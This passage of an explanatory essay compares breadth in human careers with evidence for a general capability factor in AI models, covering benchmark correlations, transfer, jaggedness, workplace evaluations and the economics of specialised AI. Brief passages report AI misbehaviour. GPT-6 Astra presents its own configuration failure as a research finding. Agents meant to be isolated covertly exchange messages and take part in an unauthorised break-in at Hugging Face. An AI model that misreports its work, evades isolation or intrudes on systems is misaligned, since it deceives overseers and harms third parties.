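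Such examples can't show whether breadth helps, because people who tried two fields and failed at both rarely get biographies. Suppose that 1,000 scientists seriously pursue a second field and 9,000 do not, and that 2 in every 1,000 of each group become famous. A book about the two famous scientists who pursued a second field could easily suggest that breadth explained their success, even though it made no difference.

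Robert Root-Bernstein and colleagues compared scientists more systematically in *Arts Foster Scientific Success* (2008), using biographies, autobiographies and obituaries to count those who had practised an art or craft as adults. Nobel laureates were more likely to have done so than members of the Royal Society and the US National Academy of Sciences, who were in turn more likely to have done so than ordinary scientists or the American public.

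The comparison of eminent scientists with ordinary scientists and the public is doubtful. The figures for eminent scientists come from accounts of their lives, while those for ordinary scientists come from a 1936 survey and those for the public from a 1982 survey. Surveys and biographies may differ in what counts as a hobby. Comparing laureates with academy members is fairer, but people write more about laureates, and longer biographies are more likely to mention hobbies.

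If the difference is real, it could have several causes. Many of the scientists, or their biographers, said that an art had helped their research. But high general ability could make someone better at both physics and music, and curiosity could lead them to take up both. Successful scientists may also have more money and freedom for hobbies.

A hobby also does not have to meet a professional standard. A physicist who plays chamber music with friends may be much better than the average person and still have no chance of joining a professional orchestra. The study is therefore evidence that eminent scientists often have broad interests and some talent outside science. It does not estimate how many could have earned a living in a second field, which is closer to what versatility across careers requires.

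### Early breadth among top performers

People may reach the top of one field partly by trying several when they are young. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth, Hambrick and Macnamara, 2025) reviewed research on leading scientists, musicians, athletes and chess players. It concluded that the best young performers tend to have specialised early and progressed fast, while the best adult performers had typically practised more disciplines when young, practised their main one less and progressed more slowly at first.

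The best young performers and the best adult performers are mostly different people. In chess, for instance, the world's top ten juniors and top ten adults are nearly 90% different people. Overlap this low is normal when the standard is extreme, even if early performance predicts adult performance. If performance in youth and adulthood correlated at .6, about 90% of the top 1 in 1,000 young performers would fall outside the top 1 in 1,000 as adults.

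The evidence on breadth is most extensive in sport. *What Makes a Champion?* (2022), an earlier meta-analysis by Güllich, Macnamara and Hambrick, covered 6,096 athletes, including 772 of the best in the world. The world-class athletes had started their main sport later than athletes who reached only national level, and had practised other sports more as children and teenagers. The researchers describe a similar pattern in science, where Nobel laureates had more experience of other disciplines than winners of national awards.

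Early breadth may help people find the field that suits them best, or teach them to learn more flexibly. But selection could produce the same pattern without any benefit from breadth. Suppose coaches choose juniors by their current performance, which depends on both talent and practice. A junior who has spent much of her time on other sports must be unusually talented to win a place. If talent matters more later, she will tend to overtake teammates who practised more, even though extra practice would have helped all of them. Comparing world-class athletes with national-class ones does not remove this problem, because both groups had to be good enough to be selected.

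Almost all of these top performers eventually concentrated on one discipline. A medal-winning swimmer who also played football and tennis at age ten may never have been good enough to compete seriously in either.

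## Whether AI systems show a common factor of capability

Researchers who look for a general capability factor treat AI models as test-takers and benchmarks as tests. A model is a trained AI system such as GPT-5, and a benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The researchers put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, as psychologists do with people and tests. If models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on the others, the scores form a positive manifold, and researchers can extract a common factor from them.

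### How much one factor explains

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models. The median rank correlation between two benchmarks was .73, where 1 would mean that both put the models in exactly the same order. The correlation was only a little lower between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding (.68), than between benchmarks from the same category (.79). (Epoch's notes on its method give these two figures the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

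The first factor typically explains 40–60% of the variance in people's test scores, and most estimates for AI are higher. Krakauer reports that Ilić and Gignac (2024) found that one factor explained about 66% of the variance in the scores of 591 models on 12 benchmarks. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found 75% for 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Krakauer's own estimate is 90%, from 19 models on five benchmarks.

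Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a first component that captures less of the variance, about half, and every benchmark counts positively towards it. The share may be lower because Epoch included video questions, computer use and a factory-building game as well as mathematics and coding. Many models lacked scores on some benchmarks, so Epoch filled the gaps with estimates based on similar models, which could have raised or lowered the share.

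Epoch also found a weak second component, only slightly larger than one would expect from random data. Models that scored high on it were relatively good at tasks that require a series of actions, such as operating a computer, and relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all made by OpenAI.

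A single number for each model can predict most of its scores. In Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the predicted score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

score = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* determines how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The researchers estimated a capability of 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an *α* of 2, the formula therefore predicts 31% for GPT-4 and 79% for GPT-5.

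Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It explained an average of 71% of the variance in benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% in those with more than 40. They had also used these scores to estimate the models' capabilities, so the formula would probably predict new scores less accurately. The models also range from fairly weak to very strong, which makes their scores easier to predict.

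### Adjusting for release date

If a psychologist tested children aged 5 to 15 together, vocabulary and arithmetic scores would be very highly correlated, because older children are better at both. Psychologists adjust for age to avoid this. AI researchers face the same problem with release dates, because later models are better at nearly everything. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its overall capability index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

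Progress over time can produce a large common factor without any shared ability. In Krakauer's data, release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance in each benchmark. If release date accounted for 60% of the variance in each of five benchmarks that had nothing else in common, any two would correlate at .60. The first component would then explain 68% of the variance, more than the g factor usually explains in people.

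Krakauer removed the trend by comparing each model's score with the score expected from its release date. The first component then explained 77% of the variance instead of 90%. All ten correlations between the five benchmarks remained positive and averaged .71. So models that do unusually well for their release date on one benchmark tend to do so on the others.

This is good evidence that the factor is more than a trend over time, although it comes from only 19 models. But adjusting for release date does not account for size and cost, which can differ enormously between models released in the same month. A developer may release a large model and a small, cheap one together, and the large one will usually be better at everything.

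### Adjusting for size

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adjusted instead for model size, measured by the number of parameters (the values a model adjusts during training). The scores came from a public leaderboard and covered 19 reasoning tasks, such as tracking shuffled objects and spotting sarcasm. The average rank correlation between tasks was .64 before the adjustment and .48 after. With 19 tasks, an average correlation of .48 corresponds to a first component that explains about half the variance, similar to the g factor in people.

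Kearns argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies is largely a proxy for size. In a conventional factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance explained by all the factors. In Kearns's preferred model, which allows for size and for the S-shaped relationship between capability and scores, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. But a model that allowed only for the S-shape gave almost the same result, 41% and 37%, so the dominant factor seems to split in two because of the S-shape. The factors in these models can also correlate with each other, so the two largest may still have something in common.

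Size is only a rough measure of how much a developer invested in a model. It explained 12% to 52% of the variance in scores on the 19 tasks, and two models of the same size may have trained on very different amounts of data. Neither Krakauer nor Kearns adjusted for release date and size together, so the common factor among comparable models could be smaller than either estimate.

### Whether the factor has weakened

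Krakauer also argues that the common factor has weakened as developers have begun to specialise. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It explained 80% among seven models from the following six months, and 64% among four later ones.

The last figure means very little. Even if four benchmarks had nothing in common, the first component of scores from only four models would typically explain about 60% of the variance. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small for a statistical test.

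The comparison between the two earlier periods is better. On five benchmarks, with seven models in each period, the share fell from 92% to 77%. But average scores also rose from 59% to 80%, so the correlations may have weakened only because some benchmarks had become too easy for the best models.

Krakauer's claim that some skills come at the expense of others is weaker still. After removing the common factor, Krakauer found that the remaining parts of the scores were mostly negatively correlated, with an average correlation of −.24. But the five benchmarks had almost equal weight in the factor, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average from its scores. Each model's remaining parts must then add up to roughly zero, so positive parts must be offset by negative ones. With five benchmarks, this alone produces an average correlation of about −.25.

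### How models differ from a sample of people

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard. Many were modified copies or mixtures of a small number of original models. Such closely related models are likely to perform similarly, so the number of models in a study can greatly exaggerate how much independent evidence it has.

Hardy and colleagues took some account of who made each model and how, and still found a general factor. A general factor plus a separate factor for each of the six benchmarks fitted the scores better than either a general factor alone or six unrelated factors, so each benchmark also measures something of its own. Larger models reliably scored higher on the general factor.

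Models may also do well on many benchmarks because they trained on much of the same text from the internet. That text may include the benchmark questions, in which case a high score partly reflects memory. Developers also know which benchmarks their customers look at and can train for all of them. Similarly, a school that coached its pupils for every part of an IQ test would raise all their scores without necessarily making them better at anything else.

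The ADeLe Team, which is developing another way to measure AI capabilities, adds that factor analysis needs a fairly stable population and a wide range of tests. Neither is easy to achieve in AI. If every model in a sample has an ability, or none does, that ability causes no differences between them and the analysis can't detect it. The same is true of the g factor in people, but human abilities change slowly, whereas all AI models may be able to do something one year that none could do the year before.

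The team instead defines 18 capabilities in advance, such as reasoning, attention and knowledge of particular sciences, rates how much of each a task requires, and compares those demands with each model's record. It used this method to predict whether each of 15 models would succeed on individual questions from tasks it had held back. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, the method would rank the first as the more likely success between 73% and 85% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. This is useful because the method can predict which tasks a model will fail, as well as which of two models is better.

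### Deep and contingent explanations

A common factor can have different causes in AI, as it can in people. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving that ability makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability requires separate work, and models improve at many things because developers do the work for each one.

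Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, but the worlds differ in transfer, which is how much training in one domain improves performance in another. Suppose a developer wants to raise a model's score by one point in each of ten domains. One unit of training in a domain raises the score there by one point, and some share of that gain carries over to every other domain. If gains from different domains add up, the developer needs the following amounts of training.

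| Share of a gain that carries over | Training needed across the ten domains | Gain in an eleventh domain with no training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (contingent) | 10 units | 0 |
| .1 | 5.3 units | 0.53 points |
| .3 | 2.7 units | 0.81 points |
| 1 (deep) | 1 unit | 1 point |

All ten domains improve by exactly one point in every row, so we can't tell from their scores which row is correct. The rows differ in the cost and in the eleventh domain. Even modest transfer from each of many domains could make a model much better at work its developer never trained it for. The table probably exaggerates this effect, because training in law and training in accounting may teach some of the same things, in which case their benefits would not simply add up.

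For careers, the most important case is an occupation for which there is little training data. If AI is close to the deep world, a model that improves at programming and mathematics should also improve at that occupation. If AI is close to the contingent world, the model will improve at it only when somebody collects the data and trains for it.

#### Evidence on transfer

The most direct test would be to take two copies of a model, train one of them further on a subject such as mathematics, and compare both on law and medicine. Comparisons between finished models are much less informative because developers usually change many things at once.

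Past AI systems include examples of both narrow and broad ability. AlphaGo, which DeepMind built to play the board game Go, became better than any person at it but could do nothing else. Language models learned to predict the next word of ordinary text and then outperformed specialised systems at many language tasks. Ordinary text contains arguments, translations and worked calculations, so these models had, in effect, trained in many domains at once, and their breadth may reflect less transfer than it seems to.

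Epoch AI regards its second component as weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on multi-step coding tasks, and the resulting models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in their formula's errors. Claude models scored higher than predicted on a programming benchmark and lower on one that used images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the opposite.

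These results suggest that transfer is incomplete, but it could still be substantial. Even if 30% of every gain carried over, a developer that concentrated on coding would still produce models that were relatively weaker at mathematics. Transfer can also be negative. Hardy and colleagues also found that further training after a model's initial training can raise scores on some benchmarks and lower them on others, and that as models get larger, their scores can improve on one benchmark while getting worse on another.

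Developers also spend heavily on specialised training material, such as simulated tasks from particular industries. They would have less reason to do so if training in one domain improved all the others equally. Epoch AI considers this stronger evidence for the contingent world than the second component is, but notes that training on such material might still transfer a lot to other domains.

Differences between the leading models are small compared with the rate of progress. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's overall index, ahead of 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. If the two scales are comparable, that three-point gap equals about two and a half months of progress at 14 points a year. So a developer that neglects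 a domain does not seem to fall far behind in it, either because capability transfers from other domains or because no leading developer neglects an important domain for long.

#### Testing models on something unusual

Epoch AI suggests testing models on an unusual benchmark they could not have trained for, and checking whether the scores still follow the general factor. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what a model was trained on. Benchmarks where the best models do badly may also get more attention, which would make exceptions to the general factor look more common than they are.

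Haznitrama and colleagues came fairly close to running this test by adapting three tasks that psychologists use to study basic mental abilities. The tasks involve completing abstract patterns, searching boxes for hidden tokens, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, the average score on these tasks correlated at .86 with the average on standard benchmarks. This supports a broad common factor, but scores on the abstract patterns were almost unrelated to the benchmark average (.09) when the models saw the patterns as pictures.

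Both correlations are imprecise because they come from ten models or fewer. The tests are also well known, so the models' training data probably included descriptions of them, although that is different from training on the tests themselves.

### Why a common factor does not make models even

Jaggedness is unevenness in an AI system's performance across tasks, usually judged against people. A model may solve a problem that most mathematicians can't and then produce a chart that no competent designer would accept. Jaggedness seems to contradict the evidence for a common factor. The ADeLe Team argues that models can't both be jagged and have only one to three underlying capabilities.

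The two are in fact compatible, as these invented scores show.

| | Mathematics | Contract law | Graphic design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Model B | 70 | 50 | 30 |
| Model C | 90 | 70 | 50 |
| Typical professional in that field | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Scores in every pair of subjects correlate perfectly across the three models, and one factor explains 100% of the variance. Yet each model scores 40 points higher in mathematics than in graphic design. This gap is an example of jaggedness, which is a difference between tasks within one model. Factor analysis cannot detect it because the factor describes differences between models, and all three have the same weakness in design.

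If AI systems have a common factor of capability, a better model will be good at more occupations, but it will reach the professional standard in some long before others. In the table, Model A is below the standard in every field, Model B is above it in one, and Model C is above it in two. Model C still couldn't do a job that required 60 in all three subjects, even though its average is 70. Process overlap theory implies something similar about people who are weak in one domain.

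Raw scores alone cannot show jaggedness. A model that gets 90% on an easy law exam and 40% on a very hard mathematics exam may be better at mathematics than at law, relative to human performance. The last row of the table is therefore necessary, and researchers need to give people the same tasks.

#### What people and models find difficult

Haznitrama and colleagues compared models with eleven people on the search for hidden tokens. The best strategy is to avoid boxes already searched, and people mainly struggled to remember which those were. The researchers gave the models a complete record of their earlier moves, so the models had nothing to remember. Several models still scored close to zero on the harder version with pictures. In one comparison, GPT-5's score rose from .63 to .99 when the researchers also described the picture in words, even though the description added no new information.

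The versions of the tests that were hardest for people were also different from those that were hardest for most of the models. When the versions were ranked by difficulty for each person, the rankings for two people typically correlated at .79. The rankings for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched people's about as closely (.72 and .79), but for the other eight models the correlation was near zero or negative. A test may therefore predict a model's other abilities poorly even if it predicts a person's well.

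These models date from 2025, and some well-known gaps have since closed. Abstract puzzles used to be a standard example of something easy for people and hard for AI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, part of a series of puzzle tests that François Chollet began to measure reasoning on unfamiliar problems. The model also scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics.

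Jaggedness remains, but it has become harder to describe. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. This definition leaves out work with physical objects or other people, so it excludes most complete jobs. Mollick considers Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" rather than fully AGI because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. These gaps are no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts.

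### Performance on professional work

Evaluations based on professional tasks come closest to testing whether a model could do many careers, but they differ in how they choose the work. Kan and colleagues, who made the GDPx benchmark, criticise OpenAI's GDPval (2025) and similar evaluations for choosing fields by their share of the economy or from an official list of occupations. They prefer fields where they expect the most advanced AI to be worth the most money.

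Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, describe 206 tasks in 11 fields:

- law, finance and quantitative trading
- chip design, hardware design and materials science
- biology and cybersecurity
- software engineering, AI alignment and the use of AI to improve AI

The best model scored 12% when GDPx launched at the start of November 2026. By 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra led with 19.3%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 16.4%. Google's best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 10.9%.

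The order of the developers was fairly consistent across fields, as we would expect if there were a common factor. Kan and colleagues report that Google's models were behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI in nearly every field. But GPT-6.2 Astra, which ranked first overall, was weak at software engineering, and Gemini 4 Neon, which ranked sixth overall, was the best at biology.

Kan and colleagues think Neon probably leads in biology because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models more often refuse biology tasks or have safety filters that block them. The result may therefore have little to do with ability. Human careers present a similar problem, since a person who never practised medicine may have been unable, unwilling or not allowed to. With AI, researchers can at least see when a model refuses. Kan and colleagues also published a ranking that leaves out the three fields where safety filters sometimes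 intervene.

Scores on other professional tasks are much higher. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* include tasks from investment banking, corporate law and management consulting that would take a professional several hours. The best model listed, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored 75.5% (±4.7 points). Mercor recruits experts to help train and test AI, so it has a commercial interest in such benchmarks. The gap between 75.5% and 19.3% does not measure how much better models are at banking than at chip design, because the two benchmarks differ in difficulty and scoring. GDPx, for instance, gives no partial credit for law and finance in its main ranking.

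#### Whether the work is good enough

A common factor can help predict which of two models will do a job better, but not whether either will do it well enough. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics, and judged the results by the standards they apply to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would still have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

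The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that require judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to follow but still designed a graphic too cluttered to communicate much.

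Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan made a broader version of this point in November 2026. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended tasks. If they are right, progress on benchmarks will tend to overstate progress in whole occupations, because benchmark designers need tasks they can mark. Such tasks are also easier to train models on, since developers can reward correct answers automatically.

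Many occupations combine tasks that have a right answer, where models seem to be stronger, with tasks that may not have one. A lawyer, for example, checks citations but also advises clients on whether to settle. A model could therefore be very useful in law, medicine and engineering without being able to replace a professional in any of them.

A model can also improve overall while getting worse at part of a job. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, gave GPT-6 Astra simulated projects that would take several weeks and involve thousands of files. The model did considerably better overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and its analysis was better, but it presented its work less well.

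In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six newer models on Epoch's tasks, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's capability index. None met the standard for employees. The tasks come from one small research organisation, so models may do better or worse in other workplaces.

However, some individual tasks do cross the threshold. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task from their evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates basic charting in its daily work, but its staff still design the more complicated graphics.

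## Whether the human reasons for specialising apply to AI

People specialise because their hours are limited, learning is slow, nobody can directly copy another person's skills, and people differ in what they do well. The difficulty of coordinating specialists limits how far they specialise. A trained model differs from a person on each of these points, so AI systems may not divide work as people do.

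### Limited hours and shared training costs

A person who takes up a second profession has to spend years studying for it and then has fewer working hours for the first. An AI developer pays to train a model once and can then run many copies with the same skills, so some copies can do legal work while others do engineering.

Suppose a developer spends $200 million training a model in law, and its copies then do 100 million hours of legal work. The training costs $2 per hour of work. If the developer spends another $200 million on medicine, and there is as much medical work to do, the medical training also costs $2 per hour of medical work and doesn't raise the hourly cost of the legal training.

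Rosen's argument that the return on learning a skill rises with how much a person uses it still applies to AI, but the relevant amount is the combined use by all copies of a model. If a rare occupation offered only 1 million hours of work, a training cost of $200 million would come to $200 per hour. Developers may therefore neglect small occupations that their models could learn.

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) presents an economic model of firms that can employ both people and AI, in which the ability to copy AI is central. Human experts are in fixed supply, so they can earn much more than the minimum they would accept. A firm that wants more AI expertise only has to pay for the computing power to run another copy.

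Compute is still scarce. A firm that can afford 1,000 copies of a model and uses 600 for legal work has 400 left for engineering. But it can reassign any of them the next day, whereas Marta, the invented anaesthetist, would need years of study before she could take a legal case. Scarce compute gives the firm a reason to choose carefully which work the model does, but not to keep each copy in one profession.

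### Data for each field

People mostly learn one profession at a time, while a developer can train a model on legal, medical and engineering material together. The model can therefore learn several fields in not much more time than it would need for one, provided the developer has enough data and compute.

More data does not necessarily make a model equally reliable everywhere. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, compares a model's knowledge to a bridge. The pylons are questions the model can answer correctly, and the spans between them are questions where it has to guess from the nearest ones it knows. If the spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But the long spans make up 80% of the bridge, so someone walking across is, on average, on a span 6.8 metres long.

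Doubling the number of pylons evenly shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, and the walker's average to 3.4. The AI model is more reliable, but 80% of the walk is still on the longer spans. Putting all the extra pylons in the long spans instead would reduce the walker's average to about 2.5 metres. A developer that knows where a model is weak can therefore gain more by collecting data there than by adding data of every kind. Gans assumes that knowledge is scattered at random, so Gans's model can't show how well developers target gaps in practice.

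*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) gives another reason why each field may need its own data. Training does not penalise a language model for treating two situations as identical if the same text follows both in its training data. If ordinary writing never depended on the difference between two types of lease, a model trained on that writing could ignore the difference, and would then fail at legal work that depends on it.

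According to this theory, examples in the prompt can't restore a distinction the model has lost, but further training can. Dalla Riva tested parts of the theory on very small models trained on translations of three books, so it is uncertain how often the problem matters in large models trained on far more varied data.

### Why copies can't fill each other's gaps

People differ in their strengths, so a team can be good at things that none of its members can do alone. Imas and colleagues give the example of a coder, who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer with the opposite scores. Copies of one model, however, have the same strengths and weaknesses.

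They assume that output depends on both skills and that weakness in one holds back the whole job. They therefore combine the two scores, *a* and *b*, with the harmonic mean:

combined skill = 2/(1/*a* + 1/*b*)

For the coder, this gives 2/(1/9 + 1/1), or 1.8, well below the ordinary average of 5. The writer also scores 1.8. For a team, Imas and colleagues first average the members' scores at each task and then apply the formula. The coder and the writer average 5 at both tasks, so their combined skill is 5. The first three rows of the table come from this example, and the other rows add invented AI models.

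| | Coding | Writing | Combined skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | 9 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Writer | 1 | 9 | 1.8 |
| Coder and writer | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Even AI, one copy or many | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Uneven AI, one copy or many | 8 | 3 | 4.4 |
| Uneven AI and the writer | 4.5 | 6 | 5.1 |
| Uneven AI and a model with the opposite strengths | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The AI with even abilities is more than twice as good as either person alone but worse than the two together. A test that compared it with one person at a time would rank it first, although a firm might get better work from the pair.

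Adding more copies of the uneven AI doesn't help, because the average of identical scores is the same score. A thousand copies can produce a great deal of code, but none writes better than the first. The uneven AI does gain from working with the writer, or with a different model that is strong where it is weak. So the example gives firms a reason to combine different AI models with each other as well as with people.

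The averaging rule probably understates the advantage of a team. It lowers the pair's score for the coder's poor writing, although a sensible firm would not ask the coder to write. Suppose a job needs equal amounts of code and text, and the scores are units produced per week. If each person does only what they are good at, the pair produces 9 units of code and 9 of text. Two copies of the even AI produce 4 of each. An AI would need to score 9 at both tasks to match the pair, rather than the 5 implied by the averaging rule.

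An AI that scored 6 at both tasks would therefore do better or worse than the people depending on how well they divided their work. In practice the division is never perfect, because the writer needs to understand the code well enough to describe it.

### When AI exceeds the best human at every task

A team's average score on any task can't be higher than its best member's. If an AI scored higher than every member of a human team at both coding and writing, the team couldn't match its skill at either, however well they divided the work, so the differences between people would no longer give the team an absolute advantage.

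People could still have a comparative advantage. Suppose running an AI copy costs 1 unit of money, people and copies coordinate equally well, and competition drives the price of output down to what AI production costs. If a human team has a combined skill of 5 and the copies have a skill of 10, the team produces half as much per head, so a firm could pay each person up to 0.5. In Imas and colleagues' main example, people can get 0.25 outside these firms, so they would still take the job. If the AI's skill rose above 20, or the cost of running a copy fell by more than half, people would leave these firms.

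The full model gives similar results. Its human economy has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. The coordinators score only 1 at both tasks but help others work together. Before AI arrives, coders and writers earn 4.15 each and coordinators 2.41. An AI that matches the average person's skill and coordination cuts these wages to 2.90 and 1.30, but everyone keeps their job. When AI exceeds every human at both tasks but coordinates no better than before, specialists earn 0.39 and coordinators 0.48. Coordinators earn more because they can raise the output of the increasingly skilled AI copies.

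In this example, people could specialise in work that AI does better. Imas and colleagues stress that their results describe only the point at which AI first overtakes people in everything, not what happens as it improves further. The results also depend on invented numbers, especially the cost of compute.

Even if AI exceeded people at every task, there would still be a reason to combine different models. An AI that scored 20 at coding and 10 at writing would have a combined skill of 13.3. A team made up of that AI and a model with the opposite scores would reach 15.

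### Coordination between copies

Human organisations become less efficient beyond a certain size. Imas and colleagues attribute this to limited attention, knowledge that people can't easily put into words, and employees who place their own careers ahead of the firm's aims. Copies of one model could avoid much of this inefficiency because they process information in the same way, can pass on a complete record of their work, and can have the same objective.

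In the example, each worker has a coordination score, *c*, and the firm size that gives the highest output per worker is

best size = 1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1

where *c* is the average score in the firm. Human coders and writers have a score of .75, so their best team has six members. At .90 the best size is between 16 and 17, and at .99 it is 174. At 1 or above there is no best size, because output per worker keeps rising as the firm grows.

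Coordination can matter more than skill at the work itself. In another version of the example, people can earn 1 unit outside these firms, which is also what an AI copy costs to run. Imas and colleagues held the AI's skill at 4 for both tasks and gradually raised its coordination score. At about .85, AI firms became cheaper than human ones, and employment of coders and writers fell from twelve to zero at once. The human teams still had a higher skill score, 5, but the AI firms gained more from their larger size.

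Current AI systems seem far from this. Imas and colleagues cite tests in which groups of language-model agents failed at 41–87% of tasks because the agents worked at cross purposes, lost information when they handed over work or did not check it properly. In other tests, adding agents lowered performance by 39–70% on plans that had to proceed step by step. Those tests date from 2025, but Noam Brown of OpenAI said in September 2026 that coordination between agents accounted for less than 10% of recent breakthroughs.

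Identical copies of an AI can coordinate on a large scale without pursuing their developer's aims. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them took part in an unauthorised break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Better coordination could make AI systems either more or less specialised. In Becker and Murphy's theory, cheaper coordination allows each worker to cover a narrower range of tasks. If copies can hand over work without losing information, a firm could give each one a narrow role. But a model that knows enough law and economics can do a job that needs both without a handover, as some people with degrees in both subjects do. The more common such models are, the less firms gain from coordinating specialists.

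### The case for specialised AI

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, argue that developers should build specialists instead of aiming for one system that can do everything. They compare AI to living things, which tend to lose some fitness for one environment as they adapt to another. They argue that markets exert similar pressure, because customers abandon models that are too expensive or too inaccurate for the work they need.

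Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that made dramatic progress in predicting the shapes of proteins, using a design and training data chosen for that task. They doubt that a system built both to predict protein shapes and to fold laundry could match a specialist at either. They add that training on several tasks can worsen performance when the tasks compete for the same parts of the model.

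This argument depends on how much the training carries over between fields, and on what one compares the general model with. Suppose a developer has 100 units of training to use across ten fields, and training transfers between fields as in the earlier calculation. The table shows how much effective training a model would have in each field it covers.

| Share that carries over | One general model | Ten specialists sharing the budget | One specialist with the whole budget |
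|---|---|---|---|
| −.05 (training in one field harms the others) | 5.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| .3 | 37 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 100 |

A specialist model trained with the whole budget is better in its own field than a general model trained with the same budget, unless all of the general model's training in other fields carries over. AlphaFold is evidence for this. But a developer that wants to serve all ten fields has to choose between one general model and ten specialists that split the budget, and the general model is better if any of the training carries over. This calculation leaves out the cost of running the models, which may favour specialists.

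Goldfeder and colleagues' own goal for AI is also general. They call it Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a system that can learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. Such a system could learn any human career, though it might have the skills for only a few at any time.

#### The "no free lunch" theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to Wolpert and Macready's 1997 "no free lunch" theorem. They take it to show that no single algorithm works best for every problem. The theorem averages over all possible problems and counts each equally, which makes every algorithm equally good on average.

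Suppose someone sees two days of weather, each either wet or dry, and has to predict the third. There are eight possible sequences of three days. The rule "tomorrow will be like today" is right for four of them, and the rule "tomorrow will be the opposite of today" is right for the other four. If all eight sequences are equally likely, neither rule is better than guessing.

But real weather tends to persist. If the third day is like the second 70% of the time, the first rule is right 70% of the time and the second rule only 30%. Real tasks have structure of this kind, and a model can use it. Law, medicine and engineering all involve language, arithmetic and cause and effect, so a method that works in one may well work in the others.

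*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 forum post, calls the theorem uninteresting because an AI needs to do well only in most environments, not all. This argument works if "most" refers to the environments an AI will actually meet, but not if it refers to all possible environments, because most of those have no pattern for any method to use.

Goldfeder and colleagues accept that an algorithm succeeds by fitting the problems it faces. They use the theorem mainly to argue against definitions of general intelligence that cover everything a computer could in principle do. It is a good argument against those definitions, but it is little help in judging whether one model can be a competent lawyer and a competent engineer.

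The forum post makes a better argument for specialists, using an imaginary AI whose power is the product of its scores for social, spatial and scientific ability. If scores of (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) all take the same effort to build, they give powers of 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500. The most specialised design is the strongest, even though multiplying the scores penalises weakness.

The conclusion depends on how well developers can combine abilities. If they could join the best parts of (100, 5, 5) and (5, 100, 5), they would get (100, 100, 5), with a power of 50,000. According to the post, the parts might instead interfere with each other and produce only (21, 21, 5), with a power of 2,205, which is less than either specialist had alone. These numbers are invented too, but experiments could measure how much combined abilities interfere. Evidence that current models do well on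 many benchmarks at once makes such severe interference look unlikely.

#### Whether people are general

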